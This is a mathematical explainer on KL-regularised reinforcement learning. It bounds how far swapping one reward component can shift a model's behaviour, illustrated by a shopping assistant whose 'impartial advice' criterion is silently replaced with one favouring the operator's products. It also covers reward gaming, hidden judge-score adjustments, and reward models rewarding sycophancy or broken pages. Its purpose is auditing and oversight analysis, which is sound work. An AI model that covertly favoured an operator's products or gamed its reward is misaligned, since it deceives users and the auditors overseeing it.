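# How far one reward component can shift a KL-regularised policy: the worst-case bound and what it guarantees an auditor

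## What does one reward component do in a KL-regularised policy?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. This distribution is the model's policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Developers shape it by pretraining on a large body of text, then supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, then reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for moving far from the model as it was at the start of this stage. A policy trained with this penalty is called KL-regularised.

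The reward is often a weighted sum of components, such as one for helpfulness and one for accuracy. If someone changes what one component scores but keeps its weight the same, the trained model may change too. For an idealised version of training, we can calculate exactly how large that change could be. This matters most to an outsider who can check the components' weights but not how they score.

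### Where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its reward from comparisons in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the usual statistical model of these choices, the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the hidden quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Developers fit a neural network, called the reward model, to many of these choices so that it can score responses no person has read. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged.

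Other rewards need no raters. A rule can check whether a mathematical answer matches the known one, or whether a program passes its tests. A second language model can judge how well a response meets each criterion in a written list, called a rubric. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, uses rules for mathematics and code, a rubric judge for following instructions, and a preference reward for open-ended quality. The preference reward comes last because it carried the greatest risk of the model gaming its score.

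When several scores apply at once, the developer has to combine them. The simplest way, according to the practitioners' account *What Broke & Why* (2026), is a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

Here $r_i$ is a reward component and $w_i$ is its weight. The reward in that account had five terms, which covered correctness (weight 1.00), grounding, cost, redundancy and the validity of actions. Because the terms are summed, a model can give up some correctness and recover the lost reward on the other four, which were often easier to satisfy.

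Some developers publish their reward weights. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) studies models that answer in the user's language from English documents. Its weights are 0.5 for answering in the right language, 1 for overlap with a reference answer (measured in three-character sequences), and 1 for a judge's score of how correct the answer is and how well the evidence supports it. Each basic score runs from 0 to 1.

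Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set weights by category instead: 1.0 for an Essential item, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for a Pitfall, meaning an error to avoid. They then divided the sum by the total weight. In a rubric with one item of each category, the total is 2.9, so the Optional item's weight after division is 0.3/2.9, or about 0.10. From here on, $w$ means the weight after any such division.

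### The penalty and the optimal policy

A policy trained on the sum alone can pile its probability onto whatever scores highest, including responses that score highly only because a component is wrong about them. The KL penalty limits this. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the reference policy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

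is the average, over responses from the trained policy, of the log-ratio between its probability and the reference probability. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. (The order of the arguments matters. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ averages over the reference policy's responses and is a different quantity.) For each prompt, training then aims to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

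The number $\beta > 0$ is the KL coefficient, the price of moving away from the reference policy.

It is possible to write down the policy that maximises $J$. Take this distribution as a candidate:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives an expression for the reward:

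$$\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now put the right-hand side into $J$ in place of the reward. The $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The first is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives this proof. Zhao derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. *EXACT* (2026) does too, and proves uniqueness from the strict concavity of the objective.

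The formula holds for rewards from any source. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies it to both human preferences and automatic checks, and interprets it as a generalised form of Bayes' rule in which $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the prior and the exponential of the reward replaces the likelihood. Practical training algorithms optimise approximations to $J$, so a real run may not come close to $\pi^*$.

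When $\beta$ is very large, the exponential is almost flat and $\pi^*$ stays close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference policy could already give. A response with reference probability zero keeps probability zero, whatever its reward. Some developers drop the penalty altogether. For example, *ReasonXL* (2026) lists weights of 1.0 for accuracy and 0.3 for repetition in a run with $\beta = 0$, where the formula does not apply.

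### One factor for each component

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the optimum splits up by component:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)} \prod_i e^{\,w_i r_i(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each component multiplies a response's reference probability by its own factor, and $Z(x)$ then rescales all the responses together. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) uses a more general form of this structure. Its reward is linear in a list of features of the response, which could be reward components, and the optimal policy is the reference policy times an exponential of the weighted features.

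The rescaling is a nuisance, because a change to one component alters $Z(x)$ and with it the probability of every response. Comparing two responses gets rid of it:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\beta}\big(r_i(x,y_1) - r_i(x,y_2)\big)$$

On this logarithmic scale components simply add. A constant added to all of one component's scores for a prompt cancels, as it did in the Bradley–Terry model, so the absolute level of the scores is irrelevant. What counts is the range $R$, the highest score that the component can give minus the lowest. Weights, for their part, matter only relative to $\beta$: double every weight and double $\beta$, and the optimal policy stays exactly where it was. A weight of 0.1 therefore means little until one also knows $R$ and $\beta$. The useful combination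 is

$$s = \frac{wR}{\beta}$$

and $e^s$ is the most by which one component can favour one response over another.

Questions about behaviour usually concern a set of responses, such as all those that recommend a certain product. If the set has total probability $p$, its log-odds are $\log(p/(1-p))$, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Each added nat multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, 1 to about 73%, 2 to about 88% and 4 to about 98%.

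### A shopping assistant with one criterion replaced

*RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from a team that includes researchers at the retailer JD.com, tests shopping assistants against a catalogue of 3.28 million products. A retailer might train such an assistant with a KL coefficient of 0.05 on three criteria, each scored from 0 to 1: helpfulness with weight 1, accuracy with weight 0.5, and impartial product advice with weight 0.1.

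Helpfulness then has $s = 20$, and its factor can favour one response over another by up to $e^{20}$, about 485 million. For accuracy, $s = 10$ and the limit is about 22,000. For impartial advice, $s = 2$ and the limit is about 7.4. Impartial advice has only a sixteenth of the total weight, but a factor of 7.4 is large when two responses are equally helpful and accurate, which can easily happen when two similar products would both suit the customer.

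Now somebody silently replaces the third criterion with "favours the operator's products". Its weight is still 0.1 and its scores still run from 0 to 1. Call this a substitution. The exact optimum under the declared criteria is the intended policy, and the exact optimum under the replacement is the substituted policy. To see the difference in numbers, suppose that a customer asks for headphones and that only three responses are possible:

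| Response | Reference probability | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Impartial advice | Favours operator | Intended policy | Substituted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: compares brands, picks the best fit | 50% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 84.3% | 29.1% |
| B: recommends the retailer's own brand | 30% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 15.2% | 70.7% |
| C: vague reply, names no product | 20% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

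The exponent for response B under the intended policy is $20 \times 0.8 + 10 \times 0.9 + 2 \times 0.3 = 25.6$, compared with 26.8 for A. With only the first two criteria, B would have a probability of about 37%. The declared third criterion lowers that to 15%, and the replacement raises it to 71%. Switching from the declared criterion to the replacement therefore raises B's log-odds from −1.72 to 0.88, a change of 2.6 nats. No replacement with this weight and range could change them by more than $2s = 4$ nats.

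Response C has a low probability under either policy. It scores 0.2 lower than the others on helpfulness, which lowers its log-odds against them by 4 nats, and the third criterion can shift those log-odds by at most 2 nats. A small component mostly affects the choice between responses that the large components score about equally. In a shop, the choice between the house brand and a rival's product may be such a case.

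A KL coefficient of 0.05 is not an extreme choice for such an example. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), from Microsoft, gives a weight of 1/13 to a repetition penalty and sets $\beta$ to 0.001. Put into the formula, that weight and that $\beta$ would give a component of range 1 an $s$ of about 77. (Microsoft trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt, so the figure does not carry over directly.)

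### What an auditor can see

Suppose an outside auditor examines the retailer's assistant. The auditor can confirm from the training configuration that there are three components with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.1, that every score lies between 0 and 1, and that $\beta$ is 0.05, but cannot see what the third component rewards. The auditor cannot detect the substitution in this weight-only audit, because every number available to check is the same before and after. The component's name in the configuration file can also remain "impartial product advice".

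An auditor could end up in this position because the wording of a criterion, or the prompt that a judge model receives, is commercially confidential. The retailer may agree to show the numbers but not the text. Developers share few such details even when no audit is expected. Chang and colleagues complain that published training recipes leave out information another team would need.

Even full access is not enough to establish what a component scores when it is a neural network. *E-GenRM* (2026), for example, is a reward model for shopping agents that learns to judge responses through supervised fine-tuning and two further training stages. What such a network scores depends on its trained parameters, so an auditor cannot determine it from the component's label.

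*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model's label can be a poor guide to what it rewards, even when nobody intends the mismatch. The OpenAI team trained a system to write rubrics that reproduce a reward model's preferences. One reward model was trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. Its extracted rubrics favoured accepting the user's premise, answering in a confident tone and giving concrete output, even with minor inaccuracies. Another reward model, trained on people's judgements of which web page looked better, preferred a page with broken buttons because of its layout. The extracted rubrics are only approximate (for the first model they matched its preferences on about 76% of held-out pairs), but that does not easily explain the preference for the page with broken buttons.

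Splitting the reward into readable criteria makes unwanted incentives easier to find. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models into 329 rubric items, and fitted a weighted sum over the 89 that varied in their experiments. Among the fitted weights they found an incentive for sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever the user already believes, and they corrected it. They could recognise the incentive because they knew what each item scored, which an auditor given only the 89 weights would not know.

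Hand-written rules are easier to inspect than networks, but their names can mislead too. In *What Broke & Why*, the training software passed the reward function only the text of the model's solution and the correct answer. The developers had to parse that text for grounding, cost and redundancy, so a component labelled "cost" scored whatever the parser found.

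## How far can one component move the probability of a response?

When the retailer's assistant lost its impartial-advice criterion, the log-odds of the house-brand response rose by 2.6 nats, and no replacement of that weight and range could have raised them by more than 4. To see where both numbers come from, write $r$ for the declared component and $r'$ for its replacement, and let

$$\delta(x,y) = r'(x,y) - r(x,y)$$

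be the new score minus the old. The reference policy, the other components and $\beta$ stay as they were, so the substitution changes the exponent for response $y$ by $w\,\delta(x,y)/\beta$ and by nothing else. Dividing the closed-form optimum after the substitution by the one before it gives

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{sub}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{int}}(y \mid x)} = e^{\,w\delta(x,y)/\beta}\;\frac{Z_{\mathrm{int}}(x)}{Z_{\mathrm{sub}}(x)}$$

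where $\pi_{\mathrm{int}}$ is the intended policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{sub}}$ the substituted one. The two normalisers have a simple relation. Every term in $Z_{\mathrm{sub}}$ is the matching term in $Z_{\mathrm{int}}$ times $e^{w\delta/\beta}$, so $Z_{\mathrm{sub}}/Z_{\mathrm{int}}$ is the average of that factor over responses from the intended policy. Hence

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{sub}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{int}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,w\delta(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{int}}}\big[e^{\,w\delta(x,y')/\beta}\big]}$$

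For the headphones, $w/\beta = 2$. Response B (the house brand) gains 0.6 on the third criterion, so its factor is $e^{1.2}$, or 3.32. Responses A and C both lose 0.7, so their factor is 0.247. The average factor under the intended policy is 0.715. B's probability is therefore multiplied by 3.32/0.715, or 4.65, and rises from 15.2% to 70.7%, while the other two fall to about a third of their original probabilities. Because each factor is divided by the average, a response can become less likely even though its own score went up, if the scores of more likely responses went up more.

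Comparing two responses removes the average:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{sub}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{sub}}(y_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{int}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{int}}(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{w}{\beta}\big(\delta(x,y_1) - \delta(x,y_2)\big)$$

This is an equality, and it holds for any reference policy and any other components. For B against A, it gives $2 \times (0.6 + 0.7) = 2.6$ nats.

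Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Radioactive Feedback*, prove the same identity for a different purpose, which is to let the provider of a judge model tell whether somebody trained another model on the judge's scores. Their judge scores responses from 0 to 100. If a response scores at least 60 on ordinary quality, the judge secretly adds 5 points when the response shows a chosen feature (such as one kind of quotation mark, or a solution that closes with "So" rather than "Therefore") and subtracts 5 when it shows the opposite. In effect, this adds a component with a range of 10 points. On a set of mathematics word problems, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters showed the chosen feature 64.9 percentage points more often than a copy trained on unaltered scores, while its accuracy rose by 1.6 points. A smaller Qwen model moved by only 6 to 12 points on mathematics. These results cannot test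 the formula, because Li and colleagues trained with GRPO and warn that their $\beta$ does not correspond to the raw scores. But they do show that a component with a tenth of the judge's range can greatly change how often a feature appears when the rest of the reward barely depends on that feature.

### Adding a component, and replacing one

How large the shift can be depends on how far apart $\delta(x,y_1)$ and $\delta(x,y_2)$ can lie. Suppose that the retailer adds a component where there was none. Every old score is then zero and every new score lies between 0 and $R$, so the two changes differ by at most $R$, and the log-odds move by at most

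$$\frac{wR}{\beta} = s$$

Deleting a component is the same calculation with the sign reversed.

A substitution has more room. Response $y_1$ may have scored 0 under the declared criterion and score $R$ under the new one, so that its $\delta$ is $R$. Response $y_2$ may have gone the other way, so that its $\delta$ is $-R$. The two changes now differ by $2R$, and the limit is

$$\frac{2wR}{\beta} = 2s$$

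A substitution is equivalent to a deletion followed by an addition. If the declared component lowered $y_1$ by $s$ nats, deleting it reverses that reduction, and the replacement can then raise $y_1$ by another $s$. By the same reasoning, the limit for a replacement with a different weight $w'$ and range $R'$ is $(wR + w'R')/\beta$. If only the criterion's weight changes, the limit is $|w' - w|R/\beta$.

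Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, give bounds for both cases when rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the notation used here, a response's probability under the optimal policy is within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of its reference probability, and its probabilities under the optimal policies for two different rewards are within a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$ of each other. The reference policy is optimal when there is no reward, so the first bound applies to adding a reward and the second to replacing one reward with another.

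Changing what a component of weight $w$ and range $R$ rewards can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most $e^{2s}$. The declared component can favour one response by up to $e^s$, and its replacement can favour the other by the same factor. It is easy to use $e^s$ for a substitution by mistake, which would be right if the declared component had been neutral between the two responses. For the impartial-advice component, the correct factor is 54.6 and the mistaken one is 7.4. A behaviour that the intended policy shows 10% of the time could reach 85.8%, but the mistaken factor would give a ceiling of 45.1%.

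The same doubling occurs in differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's record can affect an algorithm's output. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) recall in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* that a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ for adding or removing a record becomes $2\varepsilon$ for swapping one record for another. Anyone who borrows a privacy bound therefore has to check whether it covers adding and removing records or swapping them.

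It is also possible to make the opposite error and use a bound that is larger than necessary. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of $2\Delta/\beta$ for KL-regularised policies, where $\Delta$ is the largest change in any response's total reward. For a substitution, $\Delta = wR$ and the bound is $2s$, which is correct. For an added component scored from 0 to $R$, $\Delta$ is also $wR$, so the bound is again $2s$, although $s$ would be enough. Because $\Delta$ records only the size of the changes, the bound has to allow for some scores rising by $wR$ while others fall by $wR$, but adding this component cannot lower any score. Subtracting $R/2$ from all of the component's scores leaves the policy unchanged and halves $\Delta$, so the lemma then gives $s$. *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Mai and Jaillet, 2021) has a factor of two for the same reason. It bounds the change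 in a policy when the error in each action's estimated value is at most a given amount, and errors of that size can raise one action's value while lowering another's.

### From two responses to a whole behaviour

A regulator is unlikely to care about one exact string of words. "Recommends the house brand" covers an enormous number of possible responses, and one might worry that the shifts pile up as the set grows. They don't. Let $S$ be any set of responses. Its odds under the substituted policy are

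$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{sub}}(S)}{1-\pi_{\mathrm{sub}}(S)} = \frac{\sum_{y \in S} \pi_{\mathrm{int}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,w\delta(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y \notin S} \pi_{\mathrm{int}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,w\delta(x,y)/\beta}}$$

since the normaliser cancels once more. No factor in the top sum exceeds $e^{s}$, so the top is at most $e^{s}$ times the intended probability of $S$. No factor in the bottom sum is below $e^{-s}$, so the bottom is at least $e^{-s}$ times the intended probability of everything else. The odds therefore grow by at most $e^{2s}$, whether $S$ contains one response or a billion. (The argument also works for the odds between any two separate sets of responses.)

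Turning odds back into probabilities, a behaviour with intended probability $p$ has a substituted probability of at most

$$\frac{p\,e^{2s}}{1-p+p\,e^{2s}}$$

and, by the same argument with the roles exchanged, at least

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,e^{2s}}$$

With the impartial-advice component, where $s = 2$, the limits are these:

| Intended probability | Highest after adding such a component | Lowest after a substitution | Highest after a substitution |
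|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 7.4 in a million | 0.02 in a million | 55 in a million |
| 1% | 6.9% | 0.02% | 35.5% |
| 10% | 45.1% | 0.2% | 85.8% |
| 50% | 88.1% | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 14.2% | 99.8% |

For rare behaviours, the probability itself can grow almost 55-fold. This factor shrinks as $p$ increases, because no probability can exceed 100%. The same 4 nats leave a one-in-a-million response very rare, but they can make a habit that appears in one answer out of ten the assistant's normal behaviour.

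In practice, people measure a behaviour as a rate over many prompts, and the rate usually varies from prompt to prompt. The upper limit still holds for the average rate. The limit is a concave function of $p$, so the average of the limits for individual prompts never exceeds the limit for the average rate. Suppose the assistant recommends the house brand to 20% of customers who ask about headphones and to none who ask about books. If the two groups are the same size, the average rate is 10% and the limit in the table is 85.8%. The worst substitution could raise the headphone rate to 93.2% but would leave the book rate at zero, for an average of 46.6%.

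### A reversed criterion reaches the limit

Could a cleverer proof give something smaller than $2s$? Two responses are enough to rule that out. Let the declared criterion give 0 to $y_1$ and $R$ to $y_2$, and let the replacement swap the scores. Then

$$\frac{w}{\beta}\big(\delta(x,y_1)-\delta(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{w}{\beta}\big(R-(-R)\big) = 2s$$

exactly, for any reference policy that gives both responses some probability. If the intended policy chose $y_1$ with probability 10%, the substituted policy in the running example chooses it with probability 85.8%. The case extends to whole behaviours. Take a criterion that gives 0 to every response recommending the house brand and 1 to every other response, then reverse it. The odds of a house-brand recommendation grow by the full $e^{2s}$.

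The worst case is therefore an inverted criterion, which is plausible because a single wrong sign in the code would produce one.

The substitution in the headphone example fell short of the limit because the declared scores did not use the whole range. In general, if the declared criterion scores $y_1$ and $y_2$ at $r_1$ and $r_2$, no replacement can shift the log-odds towards $y_1$ by more than

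$$\frac{w}{\beta}\big(R + r_2 - r_1\big)$$

This maximum shift is 0 if the declared criterion already favoured $y_1$ as strongly as possible, $s$ if it scored the two responses equally, and $2s$ if it favoured the other response as strongly as possible. Impartial advice, the declared criterion, scored B at 0.3 and A at 0.9, so the most any replacement could shift B against A was $2 \times 1.6 = 3.2$ nats. A replacement that scores B at 1 and the other responses at 0 would raise B's probability to 81.5%, compared with 70.7% under "favours the operator's products" and the 90.7% allowed by the general formula. Reversing the declared scores would shift B against A by 2.4 nats, slightly less than the actual substitution did, because a reversal is the worst case only when the declared scores are at the two ends of the range. Someone who does not know the declared scores has to allow for the full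 4 nats.

A substitution can also reverse which of two responses has the higher total reward, but only if their declared totals lie within $2wR$ of each other. Li and colleagues use this rule to show that their hidden adjustments cannot overturn a large difference in quality. When they add or subtract 5 points, a response that leads by more than 10 points stays ahead. In the headphone example, $2wR$ is 0.2. Response A has a total reward of 1.34 and the vague response C has 1.13, a gap of 0.21, so no replacement for the third criterion could put C ahead of A. Response B has 1.28, which is close enough to A's total for a replacement to reverse their order, as the one in the example did.

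### Changes that have no effect, and responses that stay impossible

If a replacement scores every response to a prompt 0.3 higher than the declared criterion did, the policy stays the same because the constant cancels. The constant may differ from one prompt to the next. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that two rewards lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) restates the result. The effect on the policy therefore depends on how much $\delta$ varies among the possible responses to one prompt, and a large $\delta$ alone is not evidence of a large effect.

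A substitution can change how probable a response is, but the possible responses are always those to which the reference policy gives some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, the KL-regularised optimum does too. A substitution can therefore make an honest answer very rare, but it cannot remove one that the reference policy allows.

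The first point is less reassuring for real language models, because almost no response is strictly impossible. A model computes the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that every finite response the generation rules permit therefore has a positive probability, although many of these probabilities are so small that nobody would see the response in any practical number of samples. The useful protection for rare responses is the factor $e^{2s}$, which limits how much their probability can grow. In the running example, a response with an intended probability of one in a trillion stays below 55 in a trillion. With $s = 10$, the value for accuracy, the factor would be about 485 million, and the same response could reach roughly one in 2,000.

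Wu and colleagues also give a sense of how often training brings out such hidden responses. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, sampling up to thousands of answers per question. One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved within the sampling budget, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier version of ProRL raised the single-attempt success rate from 12% to 96%, but both it and its starting model solved every question when given 2,048 attempts. Training had mostly made existing responses much more or much less common, as we would expect from the formula.

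The bound requires $\beta > 0$. As $\beta$ shrinks, $s$ grows without limit, and at zero there is no bound. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, shows that when several actions are equally good and nothing penalises distance from a reference, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make the optimal policy jump from one action to another. Suppose two responses tie on everything else, and a component with weight 0.001 and range 1 gives the first its highest score and the second its lowest. Without a penalty, the optimal policy gives the first response a probability of 100%, and reversing the component's scores drops that to 0%. With $\beta = 0.05$ and a reference policy that gives both responses the same probability, the same reversal moves it only from about 50.5% to 49.5%. Xu proves that an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy, restores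 this kind of stability but lowers the reward achieved.

### One allowance for the whole response

The limit of $2s$ applies to the shift in the log-probability of the complete response, which is what $y$ denotes in the formulas. This is much stricter than a limit of $2s$ on each token. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact for sequences of actions in general, where the log-ratio of two policies over a whole sequence is the sum of their log-ratios at the individual steps. When a substitution changes the policy, the shifts at all the tokens of a response therefore add up to at most $2s$ in either direction.

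In the running example, a response of 500 tokens has 4 nats to divide among them. A substitution can concentrate nearly all of this on the one token that begins the brand name. If the 4 nats were spread evenly, each token would get 0.008 nats, which would raise its probability by less than 1%.

The step-by-step form of the optimum explains how a score given at the end of a response affects the choice of a particular token. According to *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the optimal policy at each step is the reference policy times an exponential, just as it is for whole responses, but with $Q^*$ in place of the reward. $Q^*$ is the value of choosing a token now and continuing optimally afterwards, including the penalty for later steps. If a component rewards house-brand recommendations, $Q^*$ differs most between tokens at the point that determines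 which brand the response recommends. Where every next token leads to equally good continuations, $Q^*$ is the same for all of them and has no effect. Similarly, *From r to Q* (2024) notes that adding the same amount to all the logits (the raw numbers that a model feeds into the softmax) leaves the policy unchanged.

The same limit applies to each choice of token. Choosing between two next tokens after the same opening words means choosing between the set of responses that continue with the first token and the set that continue with the second. The argument for sets therefore applies, and the odds between the two tokens shift by a factor of at most $e^{2s}$.

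The range must also cover the whole response. Some components assign reward token by token, as a penalty for repeated words might. If such a component can give anything between 0 and 0.01 for each token, its range over a 500-token response is 5, not 0.01. With weight 0.1 and $\beta = 0.05$, $s$ is 10. Using the per-token range would give $s = 0.02$ and a misleading guarantee.

The bound applies to each response separately, whatever its length, so the chance of seeing a behaviour at least once can shift further over several responses. Zhang and colleagues note that their privacy guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of samples drawn, and the same holds here. Suppose an assistant shows some behaviour in 1% of its replies, independently each time. The chance of seeing it at least once in ten replies is 9.6%. If a substitution raises the rate per reply to its limit of 35.5%, the chance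 over ten replies rises to 98.8%, a shift of 6.6 nats in log-odds. If training instead treats a ten-turn conversation as one response, with one score per component and the KL penalty summed over everything the assistant writes, the limit of 4 nats applies to the whole conversation.

### Several components at once

When a developer replaces more than one component, their contributions to the exponent add. With $\delta_k$ for the change in the scores of component $k$, the log-odds between two responses shift by

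$$\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\beta}\big(\delta_k(x,y_1)-\delta_k(x,y_2)\big)$$

and the limit is twice the sum of the separate values of $w_k R_k/\beta$. If some components are replaced and others merely added or deleted, the former count twice and the latter once.

Replacing both accuracy ($s = 10$) and impartial advice ($s = 2$) in the shopping assistant can change the log-probability of a response by at most $2 \times 12 = 24$ nats, a factor of about 26 billion. A behaviour with an intended probability of one in a million could then become practically certain. The change reaches this limit only if every replacement favours the same responses and every declared criterion had opposed them. Replacements that favour different responses partly cancel, but someone who cannot see the criteria has no grounds for assuming this happens.

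Splitting a component into smaller ones does not change the limit on their combined effect. Ten components, each with weight 0.01 and range 1, have the same combined limit as one with weight 0.1 and range 1, so many minor rubric items can together cause as large a shift as a single item with their combined weight. Suppose all components have range 1 and the weights sum to 1. If criteria that might have been replaced hold a share $u$ of the total weight, the log-odds of any behaviour can shift by at most $2u/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$, this limit is 4 nats for a tenth of the weight and 20 nats for half.

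## How large is the change across all responses, not only the worst one?

The limit of $2s$ applies to the log-odds of one behaviour at a time. Total variation and KL divergence measure how far apart the intended and substituted policies are overall. Total variation is the largest difference between the two policies' probabilities for any one set of responses, and KL divergence is the average log-ratio of their probabilities. Both have upper limits that depend only on $s$, so an auditor can compute these limits without knowing the reference policy or the other reward components.

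### The largest difference in probability

In the headphone example, only the house-brand response B becomes more likely, rising from 15.2% to 70.7%. Its gain of 55.5 percentage points is therefore the total variation, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of responses.

To find a limit for every substitution, take any set of responses. A substitution can raise its log-odds by at most $2s$. How much probability this adds depends on the starting point, because the curve $\sigma$ that turns log-odds into probabilities is steepest at zero and flattens on both sides. The gain is therefore largest when the log-odds move from $-s$ to $s$:

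$$\sigma(s) - \sigma(-s) = \frac{e^s - 1}{e^s + 1} = \tanh\frac{s}{2}$$

The same reasoning covers sets that lose probability, so total variation is at most $\tanh(s/2)$. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. Adding or deleting a component moves the log-odds by at most $s$. The probability then changes most when the log-odds go from $-s/2$ to $s/2$, so total variation is at most $\tanh(s/4)$.

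For the impartial-advice component, with $s = 2$, these limits are 76.2 points for a substitution and 46.2 points for an addition or deletion. A substitution reaches its limit when it reverses a criterion, as in the previous section, and the assistant would recommend the house brand exactly half the time without the component. The declared criterion lowers that rate to 11.9%, and the reversed one raises it to 88.1%. A change to the component can therefore shift a behaviour most when the rest of the training leaves that behaviour evenly balanced.

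This is a special case of a theorem about Hilbert's projective metric, a distance between two distributions. It equals their largest log-ratio minus their smallest:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi_{\mathrm{sub}}, \pi_{\mathrm{int}}) = \max_y \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{sub}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{int}}(y \mid x)} - \min_y \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{sub}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{int}}(y \mid x)}$$

The word "projective" means that multiplying either distribution by a constant leaves the distance unchanged. The normalisers therefore cancel, and

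$$\mathcal{H}(\pi_{\mathrm{sub}}, \pi_{\mathrm{int}}) = \frac{w}{\beta}\Big(\max_y \delta(x,y) - \min_y \delta(x,y)\Big)$$

which is at most $2s$ for a substitution and at most $s$ for an addition or deletion. In the headphone example it is 2.6.

Cohen and Fausti (2024), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, prove that the total variation between any two distributions is at most $\tanh(\mathcal{H}/4)$, and that some pairs reach this value. (Their inequality has an extra factor of 2 because their norm sums the absolute differences over all outcomes, which gives twice the total variation used here.) For a finite number of outcomes, they show that the distributions within a given Hilbert distance of a starting distribution form a solid with flat faces, and that the point farthest from the start in total variation is always a corner. At each corner, the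 odds of one set of outcomes are multiplied by the largest permitted factor. For the general case, they merge all outcomes into a set and its complement, which reduces the problem to the two-outcome argument above.

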